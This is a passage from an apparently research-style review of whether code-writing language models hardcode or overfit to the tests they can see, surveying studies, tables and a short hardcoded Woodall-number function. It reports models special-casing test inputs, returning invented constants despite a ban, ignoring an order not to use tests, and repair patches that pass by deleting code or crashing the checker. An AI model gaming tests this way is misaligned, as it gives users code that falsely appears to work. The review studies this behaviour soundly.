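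Austin and colleagues also checked whether solutions worked on new inputs. They wrote extra tests for 50 of the 500 problems, aimed at cases the asserts had missed. The model had solved 33 of these problems by the original standard, and on 29 of them at least one of its programs also passed the extra tests. They conclude that roughly 12% of apparent solutions (4 of 33) would fail such tests.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only 33 problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 28%. It also counts problems rather than programs, so a problem still counted as a success if one of its 80 programs was hardcoded and another was correct.

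A program can fail the extra tests without hardcoding the examples. One problem asks for a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a character from a string. In all three asserts the character appears exactly twice, as in removing "l" from "hello" to get "heo". Every program the best model wrote deleted all occurrences of the character, which is right for "hello" but wrong for "hellolloll".

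Deleting every occurrence of the character is a general rule that happens to fit the examples, but the examples may not have caused the model to use it. Austin and colleagues noticed elsewhere that the model often solved a more common problem with similar wording. For instance, when asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, it returned the largest digit. Deleting every occurrence of a character is a more common task than deleting the first and last, so the model might have written the same program without seeing any asserts.

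The one clear case of hardcoding they print concerns Woodall numbers, which have the form *n* × 2ⁿ − 1 and begin 1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383. The asserts state that 383 is a Woodall number and that 254 and 200 are not. The model's program was, in effect:

```python
def is_woodall(n):
    result = False
    if n == 383:
        result = True
    return result
```

The program rejects 1, 7 and every other Woodall number except 383. The tests were visible, and 383 almost certainly came from them, so this is a good example of the weak analogue of test gaming. There is no evidence that the model had reason to know better. The prompt told it to pass the tests, and nobody checked whether it could say what a Woodall number was. In a separate experiment, even the best models generally could not predict a program's output for a given input, so the model may not have been able to tell that its own function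 fails on 7.

This case also shows that comparing prompts with one assert to prompts with three can miss some hardcoding. For a yes-or-no function, a program that hardcodes a single True can pass all three tests, so some hardcoded programs would have passed even when the prompt showed only one assert. Such cases would have to be common to change the overall conclusion, and Austin and colleagues judged from their results that overfitting to the asserts was not widespread.

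### What bug taxonomies record

Researchers who classify faulty programs have found code that depends too heavily on the prompt's examples, but little of it is hardcoding in the strict sense. The closest match is the "prompt-biased code" category in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*.

Reviewers labeled 333 buggy programs written for CoderEval, a benchmark of functions from real open-source projects, and could give a program more than one label. "Prompt-biased" made up 6.52% of the labels, which works out at 32 programs, or just under 10% of the sample. It made up 8.12% of the labels for CodeGen, 7.19% for Codex and 3.55% for PanGu-Coder, but these shares correspond to only 16, 11 and 5 programs, too few to rank the models.

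In the printed example, Codex was asked to return each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbors. The docstring illustrates this with a four-cornered shape, ABCD, for which the answer is DAB, ABC, BCD and CDA. Codex's program picks out four groups of three corners by their position in the list. It is correct for any shape with four corners, crashes on a triangle, and gives a wrong answer for a pentagon. The program relies on the example's number of corners but does not store its output, so this is overfitting to a visible example rather than hardcoding.

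The 32 programs do not give a base rate for either behavior across all the three models' answers, because the sample contained only programs that had failed their tests. The category also includes programs misled by a word in the prompt. On the other hand, CoderEval prompts generally contain no examples, which probably lowered the count.

A survey of 34 practitioners and researchers gives some support to that last point. Respondents put prompt-biased code among the bugs they met most often, and one said it happened when the docstring had too many examples and the prompt required the code to pass tests. The response rate was 9% and the answers relied on memory, so the survey is better evidence that the problem occurs than of how common it is.

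*A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) is a later taxonomy that covers stronger models. It classifies mistakes in Python and Java programs that GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote for extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, which total 2,268 problems. None of its 17 types of mistake is hardcoding. The most common were conditions that did not match the task (15.65%), missing conditions (14.24%) and incorrect mathematics (14.24%).

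They also looked for the causes of the mistakes. They attributed 21.26% to poor input-output demonstrations and another 4.86% to overlooked edge cases, which they linked to the examples as well. To find mistakes with these causes, they collected programs that passed the examples in the prompt but failed other tests, and traced variable values to see why. They then added more examples or told the model to consider other inputs, and accepted the explanation if the new program passed every test. In one case, GPT-4 wrote a program that crashed when given no array at all, then wrote a correct one after the prompt included "You must consider all possible cases".

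This is stronger evidence than a label alone, because it involved changing the prompt. But it shows only that better examples or instructions would have prevented the mistake, not that the model fitted its code to the examples it had. The category also includes errors where the model guessed the output format wrongly because the prompt never showed it. The 21.26% is therefore best read as a generous upper estimate of overfitting among these faulty programs. The study also excluded programs that passed every test, so it would have missed any hardcoded program that did.

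### When the examples are the whole specification

Hardcoding appears more often when the prompt gives examples but no description. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!* (2024), Fu, Li and colleagues tested six models on 172 functions, most adapted from HumanEval. They removed the descriptions and named every function "Puzzle" so that the models could not infer its purpose from the name. Each model received three to ten randomly chosen examples and had to write the function in C#. If its program fitted the examples but was not the intended function, the model received new examples that exposed the difference and tried again, for up to five rounds.

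All six models sometimes wrote a program with one if-statement for each example, which Fu and colleagues call input matching. In one task the examples were 17 → 34, 35 → 52 and −21 → −4, and the intended function was to add 17. Llama-2-7b-chat, a general-purpose model from Meta, wrote three if-statements that returned the correct outputs for these examples, and returned 0 for every other input. CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, a version of Llama 2 with much more training on code, tried to find a rule but chose (*x*² − 10) mod 100, which is wrong for all three examples and so does worse on the visible tests than the hardcoded program.

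Llama-2-7b-chat had the highest share of input matching, and two of the other models had considerably smaller shares, but Fu and colleagues do not publish the percentages. Their scores do limit how often the models could have correctly hardcoded every example. Given three examples and no description, GPT-4o-mini wrote programs that fitted all three only 31% of the time, and no other model managed more than 18%. Three if-statements would have been enough, so the models did not reliably fall back on hardcoding.

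The scores also show how often a program passed the examples without implementing the right function. The table gives pass@5 for prompts with three examples, first without a description and then with a full description.

| Model | Fits the examples, no description | Right function, no description | Fits the examples, with description | Right function, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 26% | 92% | 88% |
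| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 35% | 18% | 88% | 83% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26% | 8% | 69% | 57% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 33% | 7% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemma 7B | 21% | 5% | 49% | 32% |
| Llama 2 7B | 26% | 2% | 41% | 26% |

Without a description, GPT-4o-mini fitted the examples in 49% of cases but found the right function in only 26%, so it never found the right function in nearly half the cases where it fitted the examples. With a description, that proportion fell to about 4% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 92% to 37% for Llama 2. These figures understate the problem for single-turn generation, because the "right function" columns include successes that came only after further examples.

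A wrong rule is hard to call gaming in this setting. Fu and colleagues describe a function that checks whether the third of three numbers is the sum of the first two. The examples are (1, 2, 3), which gives true, and (10, 5, 2) and (5, 2, 3), which both give false. These also fit the rules "the numbers are increasing" and "the first number is 1". A model that picks one of these rules has not broken any instruction. Its program is wrong only because it differs from the intended function, which the prompt never stated.

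A lookup table is easier to criticize, since the purpose of the task suggests that the user wanted a function that works on other inputs. Li and Ellis (2024), in *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, count a program as successful only if it fits the given examples exactly and gives the right outputs for inputs held back for testing. A lookup table meets the first condition but normally fails the second, which the model has to infer unless the prompt mentions it.

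Storing outputs can even be the right solution. In one of Li and Ellis's tasks, "NY" becomes "New York", "CA" becomes "California" and "AK" becomes "Alaska". No formula connects a state's abbreviation to its name, so their model wrote a table. This differs from hardcoding because the table included Alabama, which was not among the examples. The model had inferred that the inputs were state abbreviations and supplied the rest from its training.

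### What is known about recent models?

No one appears to have published a count of how often models from 2025 or 2026 hardcode visible example outputs in ordinary one-shot answers, though two recent studies come close.

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models, including GPT5-nano, 148 difficult Python tasks with unit tests in the prompts. They read the programs for more than 30 tasks, chosen because their results had changed most between prompts, and report that "test hard coding" happens in extreme cases. They don't say how often, and they note that their method limits what they can claim about prevalence.

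The examples printed by Ben Sghaier and colleagues are also milder than the name suggests. In one task, the function should raise an error if the country data is missing. One of the tests contains an empty set of countries, and when the prompt included that test, OpenCoder-8B wrote a program that substitutes an empty set whenever the data is missing. The program fails because it never raises the error. The same model solved the task when the prompt contained only some of the tests. It had copied part of a test into its code, which made the code worse, but it had not stored an expected output. The researchers also report that they did not observe overfitting to weak test suites, perhaps because this benchmark's tests are unusually strict.

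The closest thing to a recent count is about answers that models invented or remembered. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Cost-Efficient Large Language Models on Algorithmic Programming Tasks*, Adikari and Herath (2026) gave Gemini Flash 3, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 992 mathematical problems from the Project Euler website, each with a single numerical answer. They told the models to write a Java method that computes the answer, to keep the first version without checking it, and not to hardcode any known answers.

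Of the 7,593 methods the models wrote, 1,280 (17%) returned a constant, and 38.4% made no attempt to compute the answer. Most of the constants were not remembered solutions. Of the 1,843 stored values that Adikari and Herath could compare with a published answer, only 92 were correct, nearly all for early problems that are widely discussed online. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini used the same routine for 792 problems. The routine generated a plausible-looking answer from the problem's number, using arithmetic unrelated to the question, and was wrong every time.

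These results show that current small models sometimes return a made-up value instead of computing one, even when the instructions forbid stored answers. They don't show how often models copy visible examples, because the constants did not come from example outputs in the prompt. The models also worked through hundreds of problems in bulk using the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code, rather than generating code in a single turn. This workload seems to have affected the results. When the instructions asked for a separate file for each problem instead of many methods in one file, the share of methods with no attempt fell in all four combinations of model and tool, in one case from 87.0% to 41.8%. Each combination ran only once per prompt, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

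The missing rate would not be hard to measure. Fu and colleagues found input matching by automatically searching the program text, and a similar search of MBPP answers could find programs that compare their input with a value from the asserts. Someone would still have to read the matches, since a correct program may legitimately contain the same value.

### Why might literal hardcoding be rare?

One plausible explanation is that models learn to write code by imitating people, who seldom write a function that handles only the examples in its documentation. Training a model to predict the next piece of text also doesn't reward it for passing tests. Li and Ellis point out that there are huge collections of source code but no comparable collection of runnable code paired with representative inputs and outputs. Models have therefore had little practice at working from examples, including copying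 them. None of the studies here tested this explanation, which would require comparing otherwise similar models trained on different amounts of code paired with inputs and outputs.

The contrast between Llama 2 and CodeLlama is weak evidence that more training on code reduces hardcoding. Fu and colleagues drew it from the 15 cases where Llama 2 did best relative to CodeLlama, where input matching was most likely to turn up. Gemma 7B also had one of the lowest shares of input matching in the study, despite being a general-purpose model.

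There is better evidence that models rely less on the examples when they also have a description. Austin and colleagues varied the number of asserts and found that the second and third added little. Fu and colleagues varied the description and found that it greatly narrowed the gap between how often models fit the examples and how often they wrote the right function. Both experiments measured whether programs were correct, but neither counted hardcoded programs under each condition, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

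Another possible explanation, which seems less convincing, is that early models were poor at connecting a test with the code that would pass it, since they were bad at predicting the output of programs. But a model can copy a value into an if-statement without working out what a program will do. Austin and colleagues also took the Woodall program as a sign that their model had some abstract notion of how tests and programs relate.

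Finally, hardcoding may be a fallback for tasks a model cannot do. The Woodall problem fits this explanation because it depends on an obscure definition. So does the run in which GPT-5.4 mini invented 792 answers. It genuinely attempted only 128 problems, all among the first 200, and got 90.6% of those right. But the later problems were also less familiar and came further into a long job, so difficulty is only one possible cause. A direct test would give a model easy and hard functions one at a time, with the same kind of examples, and count the hardcoded outputs in each group.

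## What changes when the grading tests are put in the prompt?

In an experiment with five models, putting the grading tests in the prompt more than doubled the share of tasks each model solved. The models may have fitted their code to the tests, or the tests may have contained details that the task descriptions left out. Studies that grade on tests the model did not see mostly support the second explanation, though one also found more programs that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

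### Five prompts for the same task

Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested five models on the 148 tasks in the hard portion of BigCodeBench, collecting five programs per task for each of five prompts. The first prompt contained only the task description. The second added all the task's tests, introduced with "Here are the tests that will be used to evaluate your code". The third added the same tests and the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code". The last two matched the second and third but showed only about half the tests, typically two or three. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, including any not shown. The table gives pass@1.

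| Model | No tests | All tests | All tests, use forbidden | Half the tests | Half the tests, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| GPT5-nano | 24.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 24.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| OpenCoder 8B | 17.6% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 31.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 15.5% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 27.0% |

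Putting the tests in the prompt also caused some new errors. The 148 tasks have 854 individual tests in total. With all of them in the prompt, each model passed 213 to 230 tests that it had failed without them, and failed 32 to 49 that it had passed. The models are fairly small, so the results may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

### The order not to use the tests

Forbidding the models to use the tests made almost no difference to their scores. Across the table's ten comparisons of the same prompt with and without the ban, the changes in pass@1 ranged from a fall of 2.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.2 and averaged almost exactly zero. The largest change amounts to about five tasks out of 148.

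Telling the models not to use the tests did change what some of them wrote. Ben Sghaier and colleagues compared programs using CodeBLEU, which scores the similarity of two pieces of code from 0 to 100 based on wording, syntax and data flow. When Phi-4 saw half the tests, its programs scored 53 for similarity to the ones it had written without tests. The score rose to 69 when the prompt also forbade using the tests. Scores for Ministral and Qwen2.5-Coder also rose, while those for OpenCoder and GPT5-nano barely changed. The researchers take the large shifts in Phi-4 and Ministral as a sign that these models were adjusting to the instruction.

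Much of the adjustment may have been cosmetic. With half the tests and no order, Phi-4's programs had about 29 lines added and 10 removed compared with its originals. The average number of non-comment lines stayed at about 30, so most of the added lines were probably comments or blank. With the order, the number of added lines fell to about 8. Phi-4 seems to have stopped adding comments while still benefiting from the tests.

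### A forbidden signal or a missing specification?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models exploit a useful signal even when told not to. They attribute this to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text and is rewarded for using anything in the prompt that makes the prediction easier. An instruction in the prompt has to counteract this tendency and often fails.

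The rival explanation is that the descriptions were incomplete and the tests supplied the missing details. Task 1137 asks for a program that extracts data from "a given URL or local file". Without the tests, all the models assumed that a local file would be given as an ordinary path, such as /home/user/page.html. The tests instead use a file URL, which begins with "file://", and the models could not have worked this out from the description. Models that saw the tests wrote code for file URLs. In task 15, the tests expect an exact error message, and models that saw it changed their output to match.

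Ben Sghaier and colleagues acknowledge that BigCodeBench's tests are often more precise than its task descriptions. Their choice of prompt probably widened this gap. The benchmark provides a detailed version of each task, with parameter types and usage examples, and a shorter version. They used the shorter one to imitate users' natural requests. Repeating the experiment with the detailed version would help show whether the tests mainly supply missing details. If they do, the gain from including them should shrink.

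Both explanations can apply to the same program. In task 1137, the models that saw the tests handled only file URLs, so a user who supplied an ordinary path would get an error. The tests showed what the graders meant by "local file", but they also led the models to ignore another meaning that the description allows. A program that accepted both forms would have passed the tests and been more useful.

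Ignoring the order is also different from overfitting. The order is much stronger evidence on the knowledge criterion than an MBPP prompt, because it tells the model that the user does not want it to use the tests. But most of the extra programs that passed appear to do what the task's author intended, so they do not meet the failure criterion, even though the models disobeyed an instruction about how to write them. The order is also hard to obey. A programmer who has read that "local file" means a file URL can't easily write as if they hadn't, and the same prompt says that these tests will decide the grade.

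### What the half-test prompts can and cannot show

Separate scores on the unseen half of the tests would help distinguish the two explanations, but Ben Sghaier and colleagues do not report them. Pass@1 still provides some evidence, because a program must also pass the unseen tests, and one that only stored the visible outputs would normally fail them. For every model, showing half the tests produced 60% to 64% of the gain from showing all of them, so stored outputs alone cannot explain most of the improvement.

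Special-casing is harder to rule out. Suppose a model's original program fails only one test. If that test is in the visible half, as it would be about half the time, adding a branch for its input is enough to solve the task. Widespread special-casing could therefore produce about half the full gain, which is not far from what the models achieved. Counting the programs that passed the visible half but failed the unseen half, or searching for branches that match particular test inputs, would be more informative.

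The programs that Ben Sghaier and colleagues read do not suggest that special-casing was common. From the tasks they inspected by hand, which were not a random sample, they describe four ways in which models responded to the tests:

- **Refinement.** The model changes its code to fit behavior that the tests reveal, as in task 1137. This was the most common response.
- **Test hard coding.** Parts of a test appear in the program, often making it inconsistent with the description or with other tests.
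- **Quick and dirty programming.** The model writes code that passes but is less well organized. In task 310, which involves producing a CSV file, Phi-4 passed under every prompt. It wrote four helper functions when it had no tests and at most one when it did.
- **No adaptation.** The program stays essentially the same. This was typical of easy tasks, such as simulating dice rolls.

"Test hard coding" is too strong a name for the two reported cases, which are better described as copied fragments that broke the code. In task 985, OpenCoder substituted an empty set of countries for missing data. In task 310, Qwen2.5-Coder misused `zip`, a Python function that pairs up items from several lists, apparently imitating a line in a test.

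Even the copying is somewhat uncertain, since Python programmers often use an empty default when data might be missing, and OpenCoder could have done so without the test. In both tasks the model failed when it saw all the tests and succeeded when it saw half, which suggests that the extra tests mattered. But each model wrote only five programs per prompt, so chance could also explain a difference on a single task.

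BigCodeBench was also poorly suited to detecting overfitting to weak tests, because its tests exercise about 99% of the branches in the reference solutions. A weaker suite would make it easier for a wrong program to pass.

### Prompts with tests, graded on other tests

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first and then write code to pass them. In *Test-Driven Development for Code Generation*, Mathews and Nagappan (2024) tried a version of this with language models and graded the results on tests the models had not seen. They removed any sample tests from the problem descriptions and asked for a program. If it failed, they asked again with the public tests in the prompt. For the final grading, they used the additional EvalPlus tests for MBPP and HumanEval, and private tests from the programming contest site CodeChef for 1,100 of its problems.

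| Model and benchmark | Solved from the description | Solved after adding tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, MBPP | 69.7% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval | 78.7% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, CodeChef | 23.0% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, MBPP | 46.4% | 75.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, HumanEval | 62.2% | 75.6% |

These gains are good evidence that the tests helped models write programs that work on other inputs. They are probably somewhat too high, because models were given the tests only for problems they had already failed. A problem solved from the description alone still counted as solved, even if the model would have got it wrong with the tests. In a separate experiment, Mathews and Nagappan found that adding more tests sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Simply retrying probably explains little of the gain, since the researchers used settings that make a model give nearly the same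 reply to the same prompt.

Many of the improvements came from details that were in the tests but missing from the description. In several MBPP problems, the first program had the right logic but the wrong function signature (the function's name and arguments), and the tests showed the correct one. In others, the tests showed the expected output format or an edge case. The prompt included the instruction "Do not write code in order to satisfy the tests", but also an instruction to make sure the logic would pass them. Mathews and Nagappan did not run the experiment without the first instruction, so its effect is unknown.

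The CodeChef results are more consistent with overfitting. With the public tests added to the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo solved another 85 problems when graded on those same tests, but only 34 when graded on the private tests. If both counts describe the same programs, 60% of the apparent successes failed the private tests, compared with 36% of those solved from the description alone. The comparison is unfair because GPT-4 Turbo had already failed the first group of problems once, so they were probably harder. Also, 25 of the programs that failed only the private tests did so because they exceeded the time limit.

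### How much of the benefit comes from names and formats?

If tests help by supplying missing details, other sources of the same details should help too. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*. They took 221 Python tasks from CoderEval, removed any examples from the prompts, and tried every combination of five additions with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral. The additions included the function's signature and a pair of input-output examples that the researchers had written, usually a typical case and an edge case.

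Each of these two additions significantly improved correctness on the benchmark's own tests, but combining techniques did not significantly improve it further. A model can't hardcode answers from a signature, because a signature contains no outputs. Khojah and colleagues suggest that both additions help by showing what types of data the function should handle. This fits the specification reading, although examples can convey more than a signature when the task depends on an unusual rule.

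An earlier and much smaller comparison also found that function names matter. In *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*, Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) gave five models 26 problems and graded them partly on cases that were not in the prompt. Across all models, programs passed 222 of 315 checks when the prompt had only a description, 228 with a description and tests, and 231 with only tests, but these differences are too small to mean much. When generic names replaced the function names in the test-only prompts, the total fell to 200, so the original names had been supplying part of the specification.

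Details that seem minor can decide whether a program passes. Cui (2025), in *Tests as Prompt*, introduced WebApp1K, a set of 1,000 small web applications whose prompts consist almost entirely of tests. OpenAI's o1-preview passed 95.2% of them, but several weaker models passed fewer than a third. Cui then edited the tests for seven of the weaker models to accept details of the models' code, such as the wording of a button or an older version of the programming library. The score of Llama 3.1 405B rose from 30.2% to 88.5%, so most of its failures came from not matching details in the tests, which is close to the opposite of overfitting. WebApp1K cannot show whether the stronger models overfitted, because the same tests serve as the prompt and the grader.

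The benefit of visible tests extends to larger programs. In *Scaling Test-Driven Code Generation from Functions to Classes*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) had eight models write Python classes, which group related functions and data. The models wrote one function at a time with its public tests visible, and the researchers graded the finished class on private tests. The share of fully correct classes was 12 to 26 percentage points higher than with the best method that used no tests. The models could repair a function up to three times after it failed, so this was not single-turn generation. They averaged fewer than one repair per function, but the study does not separate the effect of the repairs from the effect of reading the tests.

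### Can visible tests help overall and still cause overfitting?

The best evidence on this question comes from *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), in which the visible and hidden tests check different kinds of behavior. The study used 31 Python tasks in which a program has to do its job and also resist an attack. If the visible tests covered one way of disguising a malicious web address, for example, the hidden tests might use another. A program that blocked only the attacks in the visible tests would fail.

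One study compared prompts with and without the visible tests in nine combinations of model and benchmark, with five programs per task. Showing the tests raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests in seven combinations and lowered it in two. Across all nine, the share rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's largest gain on a benchmark was from 22.2% to 73.3%.

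The same experiment also produced more programs that passed every visible test and failed a hidden one.

| Prompt | Programs written | Passed all visible tests | Of those, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 465 | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
| Description and visible tests | 465 | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |

With the tests in the prompt, 176 more programs passed the visible tests. Of this net increase, 115 also passed the hidden tests and 61 did not. About two-thirds of the improvement on visible tests therefore carried over to the other kinds of behavior that the hidden tests check, which is more than hardcoding could achieve.

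The other third is not necessarily overfitting, because some of those 61 programs may have replaced ones that would have failed both sets of tests. A program that blocks one of two attacks is incomplete but better than one that blocks neither. The clearest sign of harm would be a fall in hidden success, which happened in only two combinations. On one benchmark, every program that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote with the tests in view passed all of them, but its hidden success fell from 89.1% to 81.8%. In one database task, a program written with the tests in view passed them all but failed a hidden check that the data stayed intact, which the program written without them passed.

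That fall is four programs out of 55, and none of the study's comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Liang and colleagues do not report how many of the 73 programs contained values copied from the visible tests. Reading the programs would show whether the models had copied test values into the code, written security checks that were too narrow, or made mistakes unrelated to the tests.

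## Does choosing or repairing code by its visible test results produce overfitting?

Choosing or repairing code by its visible test results can produce overfitting, even if the model never wrote a program specifically to pass those tests. A system that samples many programs, discards those that fail the visible examples and submits one of the rest will sometimes submit a wrong program that happens to pass them. Automated program repair had this problem years before language models could write useful code. Filtering still usually raises the chance of submitting a correct program, even when most of the programs it keeps are wrong.

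### How a filter can keep mostly wrong programs

Suppose a model writes 100,000 programs for a hard problem and 0.1% of them are correct. If every correct program passes the visible examples and 1% of the wrong ones pass by chance, filtering by those examples keeps 100 correct programs and 999 wrong ones, so about 91% of the programs kept are wrong.

More generally, if *r* is the share of samples that are correct and *f* is the chance that a wrong program passes the examples:

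share of survivors that are wrong = (1 − r) × f / [r + (1 − r) × f]

The number of samples does not appear in this formula, so a million samples would give ten times as many survivors in the same proportions. Those proportions depend heavily on the difficulty of the problem. If half the samples were correct, only 1% of the programs that survived the same examples would be wrong.

On the hard problem, the filter still raises the chance that a randomly picked program is correct from 0.1% to 9.1%. Ten random picks from the programs that pass the filter would include at least one correct program about 61% of the time.

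An incorrect program that passes the filter meets three of the criteria for a weak analogue of test gaming: the filter had access to the tests, the program fails on other inputs, and the filter chose it based on the tests. If the model had never seen the examples, changing them would not have changed the 100,000 programs it wrote, but the filter would have kept different ones.

### Patches that passed their tests and were wrong

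Automated program repair tools try to fix bugs without a programmer. Many of the early ones made small changes to a program that failed at least one test, and accepted any changed version (a patch) that passed the whole test suite. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the published patches from three such tools.

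| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the test suite | Correct | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 95% |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 91% |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 89% |

Only the incorrect patches that passed the test suite are evidence of overfitting. Most of the other failures came from faulty testing software that accepted patches despite wrong outputs on the tests. Some test scripts checked only that a program finished without reporting an error.

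One of these faults closely resembles an agent tampering with its tests. For bugs in the programming language PHP, the testing software used the patched version of PHP to run the script that checked the patch, so a patch that made the script crash could count as a success. Of GenProg's 196 reported PHP patches, only 29 actually passed the tests. GenProg had no awareness of what it was doing, so a patch can disable its own test without anything resembling intent.

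Qi and colleagues found that 104 of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the tests had the same effect as deleting code or returning early from a function. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made that test pass. One patch removed a faulty safety check from an image library and reopened a security hole that attackers could use to run their own code.

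RSRepair is the closest of the three to sampling from a language model, because it made changes at random and used the tests only to decide which to keep. Still, 40 of its 44 passing patches were wrong, so patches can overfit even when the tests don't guide the search.

Better tests did not help GenProg find more correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the testing software, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again on the same bugs. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests to reject those too, it produced none. One likely reason is that GenProg's small changes could rarely produce a correct patch, so *r* in the formula above was close to zero and almost any patch that passed would be wrong.

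Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* that the problem went unnoticed partly because researchers had used the same tests to make patches and to judge them. Smith and colleagues instead judged patches on a separate set of tests. When a program already passed most tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. However, novice programmers also overfitted, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

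In *Automatic Programming*, a review of repair tools and language models, Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024) describe this overfitting as a serious weakness of search-based repair. They suggest that tools that analyze a program's logic overfit less because they infer a more general condition from the tests. However, Lo, Le Goues and colleagues found overfitting in such tools too.

### AlphaCode's million samples

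In AlphaCode, Li and colleagues applied the same sort of filter to programs sampled from a language model. They drew up to a million samples per contest problem, half in Python and half in C++, and ran each one on the examples in the problem statement. Discarding the programs that failed removed about 99% of the samples. Tens of thousands could still remain for a problem, but the system could submit only ten. On about a tenth of the problems, no sample passed the examples.

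To choose among the survivors, Li and colleagues trained a second model to write new test inputs. There were no correct outputs to check against, so AlphaCode instead grouped programs that gave the same outputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues suggest that this works because programs can be wrong in many ways, while correct ones tend to give the same outputs. In the example above, the 100 correct survivors would form one group, and the 999 wrong ones might split into many smaller groups. Grouping would probably help less if many samples shared the same mistake.

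With a million samples per problem, grouping raised the share of problems solved from 31.8% to 34.2% for the largest model. Without filtering, the share stayed flat however many samples the model drew. Even with filtering and grouping, the system solved far fewer problems than it would have by always picking a correct sample when one existed.

AlphaCode also entered ten recent contests on the site Codeforces, whose tests graded the programs. It averaged 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved, with a limit of ten per problem, so programs that passed the examples were often wrong.

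An earlier result on the APPS benchmark appears to show a much more reliable filter. The table gives the scores of the 12-billion-parameter Codex model at two difficulty levels.

| What Codex submitted | Introductory problems | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| One sample, no filter | 4.14% | 0.02% |
| One program chosen from 1,000 using the examples | 22.78% | 3.04% |
| All 1,000 samples | 25.02% | 3.23% |

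Submitting one program chosen with the visible examples did almost as well as submitting all 1,000 samples, so when any sample passed the hidden tests, the chosen program usually passed them too. But the hidden tests in APPS accept many wrong programs, so some of the chosen programs that passed were probably wrong.

### What the false-positive table measures

Li and colleagues estimated how common such false positives were on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, they inspected one passing program for each of 50 problems that their 1-billion-parameter model had solved. The last column includes passing programs that used a correct method but were too slow to meet the problem's limits.

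| Benchmark | Tests per problem | Samples drawn per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 20.99 | 10,000 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.77 | 200 | 30% | Not measured |
| CodeContests, before added tests | 12.4 | 1,000,000 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 1,000,000 | 4% | 46% |

The 60% for APPS means that about 30 of the 50 inspected programs were wrong. Each problem contributed one program, so a problem with a single passing sample counted as much as one with thousands. The figure is therefore not the share of all passing samples that were wrong, let alone the share of all samples.

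Drawing more samples also adds false successes on problems that the model cannot solve. Suppose one in 10,000 of its wrong programs for such a problem passes the tests by chance. With 200 samples, there is a 2% chance that at least one passes and the problem counts as solved. With 10,000 samples the chance is 63%, and with a million it is practically certain. The rates for HumanEval and APPS would probably have been higher if Li and colleagues had drawn a million samples for each problem.

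The improvement on CodeContests is more convincing, since the number of samples was the same before and after. Li and colleagues had added tests and removed problems with too few. The 4% represents only two wrong programs, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 14%, but even 14% is far below 62%. Slow programs remained common, at 42% of those inspected.

The grading tests here were hidden from both the model and AlphaCode's filter. The table therefore measures how much weak tests inflate results, and the wrong programs in it did not necessarily overfit to the visible examples. It is relevant to selection because drawing samples until one passes has the same effect whichever tests are used.

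### Can more attempts make up for a weaker model?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why a cheap model can't match an expensive one just by retrying until a program passes, when the tests accept some wrong programs. They used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests to decide when to stop, and the EvalPlus tests to judge whether the accepted program was correct. The original tests were the visible tests here, because the system selecting the program could see them.

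Generating more programs raises the chance that at least one passes the visible tests, but not the chance that a passing program is correct. If 70% of a weak model's passing programs are correct and a strong model is right 75% of the time on its first try, the weak model cannot match the strong model's accuracy by generating more programs.

Stroebl and colleagues also built a simple mathematical model of this process, with values based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. It treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% chance that a program is correct, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. In the model, every correct program passes the tests, and so does a quarter of the wrong ones.

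On an easy task, a program passes the visible tests 90.25% of the time (0.87 + 0.13 × 0.25), and 96% of the passing programs are correct. On a hard task, a program passes 34.75% of the time (0.13 + 0.87 × 0.25), and only 37% of the passing programs are correct. Across all tasks, a single attempt is correct 56% of the time, and unlimited attempts raise this to only about 72%.

The same values show why later successes are less trustworthy. The figures below are calculated from them.

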